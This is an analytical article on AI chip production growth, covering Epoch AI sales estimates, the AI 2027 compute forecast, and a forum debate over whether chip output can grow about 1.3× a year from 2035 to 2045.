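# AI Compute Production After 2035: Whether Today's Growth Rates Can Last

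## AI compute production and the question of growth after 2035

AI compute is the calculating capacity of the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, sells them as graphics processing units (GPUs); Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design their own. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *AI chips* dataset that newly sold computing power has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. Forecasters mostly expect slower but still rapid growth to about 2030. They have published far less about 2035 to 2045, although any forecast of AI in the 2040s has to assume a growth rate for those years. One candidate is 1.3× a year in chip output, though even that may be too high.

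### From wafer to data centre

Most designers of AI chips own no factories, so they send their designs to a manufacturer, which makes the chips in a factory called a fab. Machines in the fab print circuit patterns in layers onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that the manufacturer later cuts into pieces called dies. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei is the main exception, because US export controls pushed it into a separate Chinese supply chain. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, put TSMC's share at about 90%.

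The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, need data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. Designers pair them with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a vertical stack of memory chips with very fast connections. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all HBM, and Dean put SK Hynix's share of the market at about 60%. The industry is moving from eight-layer stacks to twelve and sixteen layers, which are harder to build. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 memory made up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, while the logic dies made up 13–14%.

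Advanced packaging joins the logic dies and memory stacks in one unit. TSMC dominates this step too, with a process called CoWoS. Production is quick once the plants exist, but building them takes far longer. Epoch AI's estimates assume about 12 weeks between a fab's use of a logic wafer and the sale of the finished chip, and about 8 weeks for memory and packaging.

Finished chips then go into servers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation mostly ships in racks of 72 GPUs, which server makers sell or large cloud companies assemble themselves. Data centres add networking, cooling, buildings and power supply, which are not included in the roughly $53 billion that Epoch AI estimates the four largest designers spent on chip components in 2025. Ownership at this last step is only somewhat less concentrated than at TSMC or ASML. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together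 held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

AI compute output can rise only as fast as the slowest production step allows, and the slowest step changes over time. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies, so packaging and memory were the tighter limits. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment took much of the remaining logic capacity, and AI companies could outbid those buyers for more of it. A growth rate from such a year reflects how fast packaging and memory plants can expand, and a different step may well be the slowest in 2035.

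### Units, flow and stock

Analysts measure AI compute in several units, and the choice changes the growth rate.

The H100-equivalent (H100e) measures a chip's rated speed relative to that of the H100, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2022. Epoch AI compares chips by their peak number of 8-bit operations per second, which is 1,979 trillion for the H100, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Amazon's Trainium2 reaches about 66% of that speed, based on figures in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), so a million of them count as about 660,000 H100e. Rated speed doesn't include memory or the links between chips, both of which matter a great deal for running models. When Epoch AI accounted for them in November 2026, it found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for total rated speed.

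A gigawatt of AI chips is the number of chips whose data centre draws one gigawatt of electrical power. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the compute in a gigawatt keeps rising. In Dean's forecast, a data centre needed 1.3 kilowatts per H100e in 2023 and will need 0.55 in 2027, which raises the compute in a gigawatt from about 770,000 H100e to about 1.8 million. Power figures also overstate the compute that inefficient hardware provides. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's position in AI, gives China 11.5% of the world's AI compute in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100e.

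Chip output here means the total silicon area of the AI chips that the industry makes in a year. Silicon area is the unit closest to what a fab makes, and counting chips would mislead because chips are getting larger. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to be six times as fast as the H100, with roughly 2.4× from a larger area of silicon and 2.5× from better use of each square millimetre. Gigawatts are only a rough substitute for silicon area because the power drawn per unit of area is rising. Dean's numbers imply that an H100-sized piece of silicon, with its share of the data centre, drew about 0.9 kilowatts in 2023 and will draw about 1.3 in 2027.

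Flow and stock are also easy to confuse. The flow is what the industry produces in a year, and the stock is everything in service. By the end of 2025 chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but perhaps only 16 million were running, because installation takes about a quarter. If installation took two quarters, about 12 million would have been running. The stock tripled during 2025, while the flow was 2.7 times that of 2024.

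The growth rates of the stock and of production can differ by much more than that. Europe 2031 projects about 373 gigawatts in service worldwide in 2031, with the stock growing 1.25× that year, which implies that about 75 gigawatts will be added. If production then stayed at 75 gigawatts a year for ten years and nobody retired a chip, the stock would triple to more than 1,100 gigawatts. Stock growth eventually settles at the growth rate of production, but this can take many years, so readers can infer little about production growth from a stock forecast unless it also gives annual production.

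### Chip output and hardware efficiency

Growth in the compute that the industry produces each year has two components:

**growth in compute produced = growth in chip output × growth in hardware efficiency**

Hardware efficiency here means the compute that designers get from a given area of silicon. Dean forecast that through 2027, chip output would grow 1.65× a year and efficiency 1.35× a year, so compute would grow about 2.2× a year. Dean projected that in 2027 the industry would make the equivalent of 25 million H100-sized chips, each with 2.4 times the performance of an H100, for a total of 60 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

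Chip output and efficiency are worth forecasting separately because they depend on different things. Chip output depends on fabs, tools, workers and money. Efficiency depends on denser transistors, better designs and lower-precision arithmetic, and some of its past sources are nearly used up. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have moved from 32-bit numbers to 8 or even 4 bits, which leaves little room to go lower. A forecast that extrapolates only total compute would miss a slowdown in either component.

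The compute used to train individual AI models has also grown because training runs have become longer, which adds nothing to compute production. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an Epoch AI estimate that larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute and better chips for about 27%, with longer runs accounting for the rest.

### Ten years of compounding

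Dean expected growth in chip output to fall from 1.65× to around 1.25× a year after 2027, once wafer supply became the limit. A difference of a few tenths in the annual growth multiplier leads to a very large difference in output over a decade. The table starts from 75 gigawatts of new chips in 2031 and holds power per unit of silicon constant.

| Growth in chip output | Doubling time | Output after ten years | New chips in 2041 |
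|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× a year | 3.8 years | about 6 times | about 460 GW |
| 1.3× a year | 2.6 years | about 14 times | about 1,030 GW |
| 1.65× a year | 1.4 years | about 150 times | about 11,200 GW |

Dean put total US generating capacity in 2027 at about 1,350 gigawatts. With growth of 1.65× a year, the chips made in 2041 alone would need roughly eight times that. With growth of 1.3× they would need about three-quarters of it, which is still a huge amount to add in one year, and with 1.2× about a third.

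Published forecasts offer little help in choosing a row. Dean's ends in 2027 and Europe 2031's in 2031. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extrapolates investment, hardware and energy to 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also stops at 2030 and finds it plausible that progress by then could slow, continue or accelerate. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) argues that manufacturing growth alone is unlikely to yield a cumulative 10^36 operations by 2034 because skilled people are in short supply. The International Energy Agency charts data-centre electricity use to 2035, and in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* it says use could follow a higher path after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks in chips and energy equipment. Neither *Scaling Limits* nor the agency gives a growth rate for chip output in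 the decade after 2035. The 1.3× figure comes from a 2025 online exchange in which forecasters also questioned it. Is it a reasonable assumption for those years, or should the rate be nearer 1.2× or lower?

### What the rate means for AI forecasts

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) worked out how slower growth in compute would affect what AI systems can do, as measured by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50% reliability, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

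In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by A, the quality of the algorithms, so that Y = F(A × C). Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute. The rate of improvement follows a standard equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio stays constant only if A^β rises as fast as E^λ, so in the long run algorithms improve at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. Slower growth in compute therefore slows AI progress through both smaller training runs and slower algorithmic improvement.

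If training and experiments keep constant shares of a developer's research compute, growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in that compute, so halving one halves the other. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. The proportion stays fixed only if F is a power law, which Whitfill and colleagues infer from the steady growth of both series since about 2018. They also tested this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in 30 data points, and 95% after an adjustment for uneven training data. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and they do not treat the test as decisive.

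They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028. In this forecast, an AI system with a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. To extend the forecast that far, they had to assume that compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate indefinitely, and the table above shows how sensitive the results are to long-run assumptions of this kind.

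World chip production limits how fast a developer's compute can grow in the long run, because no developer can increase its share of the total forever. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together probably used 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their compute grew a third faster than the world total, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world total. OpenAI's compute and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. If that relation held and efficiency kept improving at 1.35× a year, the time horizon would double about every 15 months with chip output growing at 1.3× a year, and about every 17 months at 1.2×. After ten years, task lengths in those two cases would differ by a modest factor of 2.2. Between growth of 1.3× and 1.65×,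 the difference would be a factor of 11.

The weakest point of the model is its treatment of labour. Experimental compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, so the model rules out by assumption a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems do the research and progress speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their results to the period before any such acceleration. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding large numbers of AI researchers could change a lot. Kwa and colleagues expected limits on compute to slow the trend only "somewhat", and thought that automated research would speed it up once time horizons reached tens of hours. But if returns to compute are diminishing, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest,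 delays are longer, and a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years instead of two.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, judged in its 2026 update that AI was already starting to speed up research noticeably. Its model includes that feedback on software, but takes the trend in compute as an input and leaves out any unprecedented speed-up in chip production. Brendan, one of its forecasters, thinks that with automated hardware research included, AI would be quite unlikely to take five years or more to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

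## How fast AI chip production is growing now

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so industry growth rates are based on estimates. The most complete public estimates come from Epoch AI, which opened its quarterly sales database in January 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e) had been sold by then.

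### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Epoch AI estimates chip production differently for each company. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the computing hardware revenue that the company reports every quarter, removes 1–5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated price. Epoch AI prices a 2024 chip from the H100's generation, Hopper, at $25,000 to $32,000, and a B200 from the newer Blackwell generation at $33,000 to $42,000. Google buys its own chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), through the design company Broadcom, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts and a model of what each TPU costs to make. The Huawei estimates come from outside analysts. The Amazon estimates rely mainly on a volume that Amazon disclosed, supported by analysts' estimates and the size of known data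 centres.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.5 H100e, so replacing both estimates with Huang's figures would add nearly 0.9 million H100e to the model's total, or about 5% of everything sold by then.

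The ranges around individual estimates are much wider. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database extend about 1.5× in either direction from the central figure. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia numbers and least confident in Amazon's, which it has already revised substantially. Its January table showed Amazon selling about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips through 2025, but the spending figures in a later Epoch AI analysis imply about 1.4 million.

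Growth rates are more reliable than these totals. If Epoch AI overstates Nvidia's prices by the same proportion every year, the growth rate does not change. Errors that vary from year to year do affect it, such as assigning too much 2025 revenue to Hopper and too little to Blackwell. The database also omits several smaller chips, including those that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, and would understate growth if these became a larger share of production.

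### From 3.3× to 2.5× a year

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022 and found growth of 3.3× a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. On 29 October it reported that the compute sold each quarter had grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

The 3.3× and 2.5× figures cover different periods, so they don't show that growth fell during 2026. The first includes the surge that followed the release of ChatGPT, when Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in a year. The slowdown is already visible in the January data. Combined sales for Nvidia and Google, the only companies with figures for both 2023 and 2024, grew 5.9× in the year to the first quarter of 2024 and 3.1× over the next year.

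Gaps in coverage also raised the January trend, because the data include AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI did not correct for this because it estimated their share of production in early 2024 at under 10%. But in its own data for that quarter, they account for about 25% of the H100e, so part of the jump between 2023 and 2024 comes from counting more companies.

Fitting a trend through the 2023 surge is an easy mistake to make. Extending 3.3× annual growth for five years gives a forecast of annual production about four times as high as extending 2.5× growth.

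Epoch AI found some evidence that growth has kept slowing since 2024, but the result was not statistically significant, and a lull between chip generations could also explain it. Nvidia had recently started shipping Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its July quarter. A new generation can raise the totals quickly. Broadcom's TPU shipments, for example, doubled to 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, with the number of chips up about 65% and more powerful models accounting for the rest. The record is therefore good evidence that the 6× growth of 2023 was exceptional, but it is too short to distinguish steady 2.5× growth from a gradual slowdown.

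### What the unit changes

H100e totals rise both when chips get faster and when factories make more of them, so gigawatts grow more slowly. The chips in Epoch AI's January table for the third quarter of 2025 had a combined rated power of about 2.1 gigawatts, double the figure for a year earlier, while their compute rose 2.9×. (These ratings cover only the chips, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much.) OpenAI disclosed that its data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its compute rose about 17-fold.

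The 4.6× growth in capacity to run AI agents comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which measures how well chips run trained models. This is about 1.8 times the 2.6× growth in rated compute, and the difference comes from hardware better suited to this work, not from the industry making more silicon. The 4.6× figure may be more relevant to a company selling AI agents, but using it to forecast fabs and wafers would be badly misleading.

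### Growth in chip output

No one publishes a direct measure of the silicon area in AI chips, but dividing growth in compute by growth in hardware efficiency gives an estimate:

**2.5 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.85**

On this estimate, chip output has grown about 1.85× a year since 2024, partly by using spare fab capacity, which the industry can do only once. The 1.35× is Epoch AI's long-run trend in hardware efficiency, which Dean adopted. Performance per watt has grown at similar rates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 1.34× a year for the machines it covers, and Epoch AI gives about 1.4× for leading chips. These gains are per watt, not per square millimetre, so they only loosely support the 1.35× figure.

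A bigger difficulty is that efficiency improves in jumps, when buyers move to a new generation. By Dean's figures, Blackwell's B200 is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but uses about twice the silicon. Speed per unit of area therefore rose only 1.25× over roughly two years, or 1.12× a year. If all the chips sold had improved at that pace, chip output would have grown about 2.2× a year instead of 1.85×.

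By the same figures, Rubin should deliver about twice as much compute as Blackwell from the same area of silicon, so while buyers switch to it, compute could keep growing at 2.5× with much slower growth in silicon.

Price-performance has moved in similar jumps. Epoch AI found that the compute bought per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36× to 1.66×. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell became dominant. Dividing the 2.5× annual growth in compute by 1.49 implies that inflation-adjusted spending on chips has grown about 1.7× a year. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending at a similar rate, roughly 70% a year, which gives some support to the 2.5× estimate.

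| Measure | Growth | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | one year (reported November 2026) |
| Rated compute sold each quarter (H100e) | 2.5× a year | since 2024 |
| Rated power of chips sold | 2.0× | third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 |
| Chip output (silicon area), estimated | about 1.85× a year, perhaps up to 2.2× | since 2024 |

### The AI 2027 forecast and its record

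Dean's April 2025 forecast that chip output would grow 1.65× a year was based on the two production steps he expected to be slowest, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Production lines for both had reportedly expanded about 2.5× between 2023 and 2024. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging 1.6× a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected a 1.6× increase in demand for its memory. Dean expected raw capacity for both to grow faster than that, doubling every year. He then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make, which gives about 1.65×.

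The calculation did not include wafers. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of the capacity of the two TSMC production lines that make them in 2023, and that they would use no more than about 40% by 2027 even if their production doubled every year.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency (H100 = 1), Dean | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip output in H100-sized chips, Dean | 3M | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
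| Compute produced in H100e, Dean | 2M | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Compute produced in H100e, Epoch AI | 1.3M | 5.3M | 13–14M | – | – |
| Total H100e at year end, Dean | 4M | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Total H100e at year end, Epoch AI | – | about 7M | about 20M | – | – |

Dean's forecast for 2025 was too low, by about a fifth for annual production and a tenth for the total. He probably underestimated chip output, since his efficiency figure for that year, 1.22, is close to Blackwell's 1.25. At that efficiency, 13–14 million H100e would require about 11 million H100-sized chips, and he expected 9 million.

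Epoch AI has no full-year figure for 2026 yet. If sales grow 2.5× again, they will reach about 34 million H100e, compared with the 25 million Dean forecast, and the total at the end of the year will be about 54 million instead of 40 million. His forecast was aggressive when he made it, but growth has so far been faster than he predicted.

Dean's estimate for 2023 was too high, which made growth in 2024 look slower than it was. His figure for Nvidia, 1.2 million H100e, is close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. But he assumed that Nvidia had only 60% of the market, which left 0.8 million H100e for everyone else, mostly Google. Epoch AI puts Google's chips that year at about 0.2 million H100e.

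Dean's forecast was further off on electricity. His table has AI data centres needing 15 gigawatts in 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that the chips sold so far would draw over 10 gigawatts by themselves, which implies more than 20 gigawatts with the rest of the data centre. Dean assumed 750 watts per H100e, while these figures imply about 1,300 watts.

The forecast that growth in chip output will slow to about 1.25× a year after 2027 matters most for the 2030s, and it remains untested. With efficiency still improving at 1.35× a year, compute would then grow about 1.7× a year. The forecaster gave the 1.25× figure in a single sentence, without a model behind it. It reflects his view that TSMC was expanding its leading-edge lines by only about 15% a year.

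### Forecasts to 2031

Current forecasts for the end of the decade differ far more than measurements of the present do. The AI Futures Project's updated forecast put the world's installed AI compute at 300 gigawatts in 2030, down from 435 gigawatts in the project's forecast a year earlier. The May 2026 version of Europe 2031 built on the updated forecast, extending it by one year with a logistic fit to reach 373 gigawatts in 2031.

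A logistic curve is S-shaped. It has the form

S(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where S is the installed total, K is the ceiling that it approaches, t₀ is the date at which it reaches half the ceiling, and r is the early growth rate. At any moment the total grows at the rate r × (1 − S/K). Growth is almost exponential while S is small and fades to nothing as S nears K.

A logistic curve is a reasonable way to add one year to a slowing series, but it builds in a ceiling. A logistic curve through 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, 300 in 2030 and 373 in 2031 levels off at around 500 gigawatts. Its annual additions peak around 2030 and drop to roughly 50 gigawatts in 2032. Nobody has given a physical reason for chip production to fall in 2032, so a forecaster shouldn't extend the same fit to 2035.

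The current version of Europe 2031 still forecasts 373 gigawatts but explains the figure differently. It starts from the older 435-gigawatt forecast and assumes slower growth because of supply bottlenecks, mainly in EUV lithography. In its forecast, growth in installed compute falls from 3.4× a year historically to about 2.2× today and 1.25× by 2031. The 3.4× is closer to Epoch AI's rate for H100e than to any recent growth in gigawatts, so part of the decline may come from a change of unit. As a check on its total, Europe 2031 calculates that the world's EUV tools could produce 390–430 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031 if half their capacity went to AI.

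Two other forecasts are lower. The consultancy Bain estimates in its *Technology Report* that global compute requirements could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by all data centres roughly doubles from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours.

| Forecast | Quantity | Level | Average growth |
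|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | installed AI compute | 435 GW in 2030 | 1.7× a year |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 update | installed AI compute | 300 GW in 2030 | 1.6× a year |
| Europe 2031 | installed AI compute | 373 GW in 2031 | 1.5× a year |
| Bain | global compute requirements | 200 GW in 2030 | 1.5× a year |
| IEA | electricity used by AI-focused data centres | 3 times the 2025 level in 2030 | 1.25× a year |

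The first four growth rates assume 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which is Europe 2031's figure. The gap between the AI Futures Project and the IEA is too large for differing definitions to explain. The IEA's 950 terawatt-hours equals an average draw of about 108 gigawatts for all the world's data centres combined. AI data centres with 300 gigawatts of capacity would alone exceed that if they ran at much more than a third of full power. The IEA thinks bottlenecks have made the more aggressive scenarios for the next few years less likely, despite booming investment.

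An older Epoch AI forecast, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, also gave a wide range. It projected that there would probably be enough capacity to devote 100 million H100e to training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

### Stock growth and company growth

Growth in total computing capacity is easy to confuse with growth in production. Epoch AI described its January result as growth in "total available computing capacity", although it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales. After a surge in production, total capacity is still small and grows faster than production does, as it did in 2025.

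If production now grows at a steady 2.5× a year, the stock will grow about 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, and its growth will take several years to slow to 2.5×. A forecaster who used the stock's 3× growth in 2025 as production's annual growth rate through 2030 would overestimate production in 2030 by a factor of 2.5.

A leading AI company's compute growth is an even worse guide to chip production, because it includes compute the company gains at the expense of other users. In Dean's forecast, the leading company's compute grows 3.4× a year through 2027 because the world's stock grows 2.25× a year and the company's share of it grows 1.5× a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. More recently, Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×.

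How much further the leading companies can raise their share of AI chips depends on how much they already use. Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier AI division and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The total is about 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million H100e that were probably running then. These estimates are quite uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, whose 90% interval is 1.0 to 2.5 million because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. If only 12 million H100e were running, the lower estimate, the five companies would have had about half.

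An earlier Epoch AI series found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3× a year since 2019. That is close to the current 2.5×, but it measures the stock of one company's chips over a longer period, so the similarity is not evidence that the industry's production has a stable long-run growth rate.

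## Separating lasting growth from one-time gains

AI chip output has grown about 1.85× a year since 2024, but part of that growth came from one-time gains. AI companies took over idle fab lines and outbid phone makers for wafers, while packaging plants caught up with demand. The growth rate that remains after these gains run out is the one that matters for 2035 to 2045. The 1.3× figure comes from an attempt to estimate that rate in a May 2025 exchange on the forum LessWrong.

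### Nesov's argument from spending

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum, started the exchange with *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). He tracked the largest chip clusters, which leading companies use to train their biggest models.

| Year | Training system | Speed (16-bit operations per second) | Compute for one model (operations) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | 7.2 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 | – |
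| 2024 | about 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwells, at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028 | the same trend, extended | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 | $140 billion |

Speed rises about 160-fold in the four years to 2026, or 3.55× a year. Nesov split this growth into spending and price-performance. The cost of a system rises 2.35× a year between 2024 and 2026. An H100, with its share of the data centre, cost about $45,000, and a Blackwell chip 2.5 times as fast costs about $55,000, so a dollar buys about 1.4× more compute each year. That is close to Epoch AI's long-run estimate of 1.39×. (The two parts multiply to 3.3× instead of 3.55× because they cover only the last two years, when growth was a little slower.)

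Price-performance can keep improving on a flat budget, but a cost that rises 2.35× a year soon becomes unaffordable. Nesov thought a $140 billion system in 2028 was borderline plausible. The same trend leads to a $770 billion system in 2030, which Nesov thought probably couldn't happen unless AI had become much more capable by then. Once spending stops rising, only the 1.4× annual growth from price-performance remains, which is about 3.7 times slower than 3.55× on a logarithmic scale.

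From 2022 to 2028, the speed of the largest system would rise about 2,000-fold. Repeating that at 1.4× a year takes

ln 2,000 ÷ ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

which runs to about 2050.

The argument holds only if something stops the spending, and Nesov gave two reasons why AI might disappoint investors. First, developers would run short of text, because a model trained on the 2028 system could need as much as 1,400 trillion tokens (word fragments), several times more than the largest public web archive holds. Second, training models to reason on problems with checkable answers might mostly draw out abilities they already had. If AI did disappoint, Nesov expected the winning companies to earn about as much as today's technology giants, on the order of $100 billion a year. If AI improved a great deal, the relevant market would be some portion of the world's wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars.

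### Counting silicon instead of dollars

The reply that produced the 1.3× figure came from a commenter with the username romeo, who is almost certainly Romeo Dean. The growth rates in the reply are those of Dean's AI 2027 forecast, and romeo has written elsewhere on the forum as one of the people behind that scenario. The reply split the growth of training compute differently:

**training compute = hardware efficiency × world chip output × share of chips used in the training run × training time**

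| Growth per year | Next three years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware efficiency | 1.35× | 1.2× |
| World chip output | 1.65× | 1.3× |
| Share of chips used | 1.5× | 1× |
| Product | about 3.3× | 1.56× |

The product for the next three years is close to Nesov's 3.55×, but the slowdown afterwards is milder, about 2.8 times instead of 3.7. romeo reasoned that chip output could grow 1.65× a year only while AI chips used 5–10% of TSMC's leading-edge lines, when AI companies could take up spare capacity as fast as the industry could supply packaging and memory. After that, growth would depend on building new fabs. The share of chips used in one training run must also eventually stop growing.

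The 1.3× was a median guess, not based on a model of fab construction. In the same comment, romeo acknowledged that it might be "too bullish" for "post-2035". According to a later comment, the two rates "could easily be" 1.2× each, which would multiply to 1.44×, almost the same as Nesov's 1.4×.

### Where the two methods met

Nesov then reconsidered the assumption of flat spending, using the dot-com boom as a precedent. The largest projects around 2000, by telecoms companies such as Global Crossing and Level 3, cost about $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest cloud companies could spend around $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. By analogy, Nesov assumed that the largest AI companies of 2050 would spend $420 billion a year, three times the cost of the 2028 training system, and put two years' spending into one system. That system would cost $840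 billion, six times as much as the 2028 one, so spending per system would grow about 1.1× a year. The second 2,000-fold increase would then arrive around 2045 instead of 2050.

At that point the two sides agreed on a growth rate for 2028–2045:

- 1.3× chip output × 1.2× efficiency ≈ 1.55×
- 1.1× spending × 1.4× price-performance ≈ 1.55×

They agreed about compute, though, and this is weak evidence about chip output. Chip output can also be calculated from the spending side:

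**growth in chip output = growth in spending × growth in silicon area per dollar**

If efficiency improves 1.2× a year, a 1.4× annual gain in price-performance requires each dollar to buy about 1.17× as much silicon each year. After 17 years, it would buy about 14 times as much. Nesov thought the cost of silicon per unit area probably wouldn't fall, because wafers are getting harder to make. Later in the thread, romeo expected silicon per dollar to improve by only about 1.1× a year and raised the efficiency estimate to 1.25×. Combined with 1.1× annual growth in spending, this implies that chip output grows about 1.2× a year. Compute would still grow about 1.5× a year, so both sides could be right about compute even if 1.3× was too high for annual growth in chip output.

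The estimated sixfold rise in cost combines a tripling of annual spending with a doubling that comes from putting two years' spending into one system. Annual spending alone grows only about 1.05× a year on these assumptions. The estimate also describes one company's largest project, and Nesov objected that the ratio of one company's spending to the global chip market had little meaning. Industry spending could grow faster than spending on any single project, for instance if many more businesses started to use AI.

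Nesov said the agreed figure holds only if reasoning training fails to work at scale and no other transformative advance arrives before 2045. Nesov didn't particularly expect both conditions to be met, but couldn't confidently rule it out. Instead of steady 1.1× growth in spending, Nesov forecast "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, when many AI companies would fail, followed by faster growth from a lower base. On that path, growth from 2035 to 2045 could be higher than the long-run average even though output was lower.

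### From a limit on money to a limit on machines

Demand has held up better than assumed in the 2025 argument. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a report by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026. They also found that the largest cloud companies would spend more if fabs could supply the silicon.

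Nesov's explanation of the slowdown has changed too. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (2026), where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building their successors, Nesov still expects the current exponential growth to end around 2028, but now because of limited supplies of EUV tools and skilled labour. Nesov expects a bigger slowdown from about 2032, when companies will retire old chips almost as fast as they add new ones.

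The 2032 slowdown is in the stock of chips, which lags production. If production stopped growing in 2028 and chips lasted five years, the stock wouldn't level off until about 2033.

A commenter objected that TSMC would not repeat its mistake of building too little factory space, and that Nvidia's planned chips would keep getting faster. Nesov replied that transistors no longer shrink much and that each new manufacturing process needs more EUV exposures per wafer. Annual compute production may therefore grow little faster than the number of EUV tools. The exception is an industrial explosion, in which robots build more robots and eventually chip factories. Nesov thinks this could multiply the compute buildout 1,000-fold by 2044–2050, so the 2026 argument implies a slowdown in the early 2030s but no steady rate after 2035.

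### How much capacity AI can still take over

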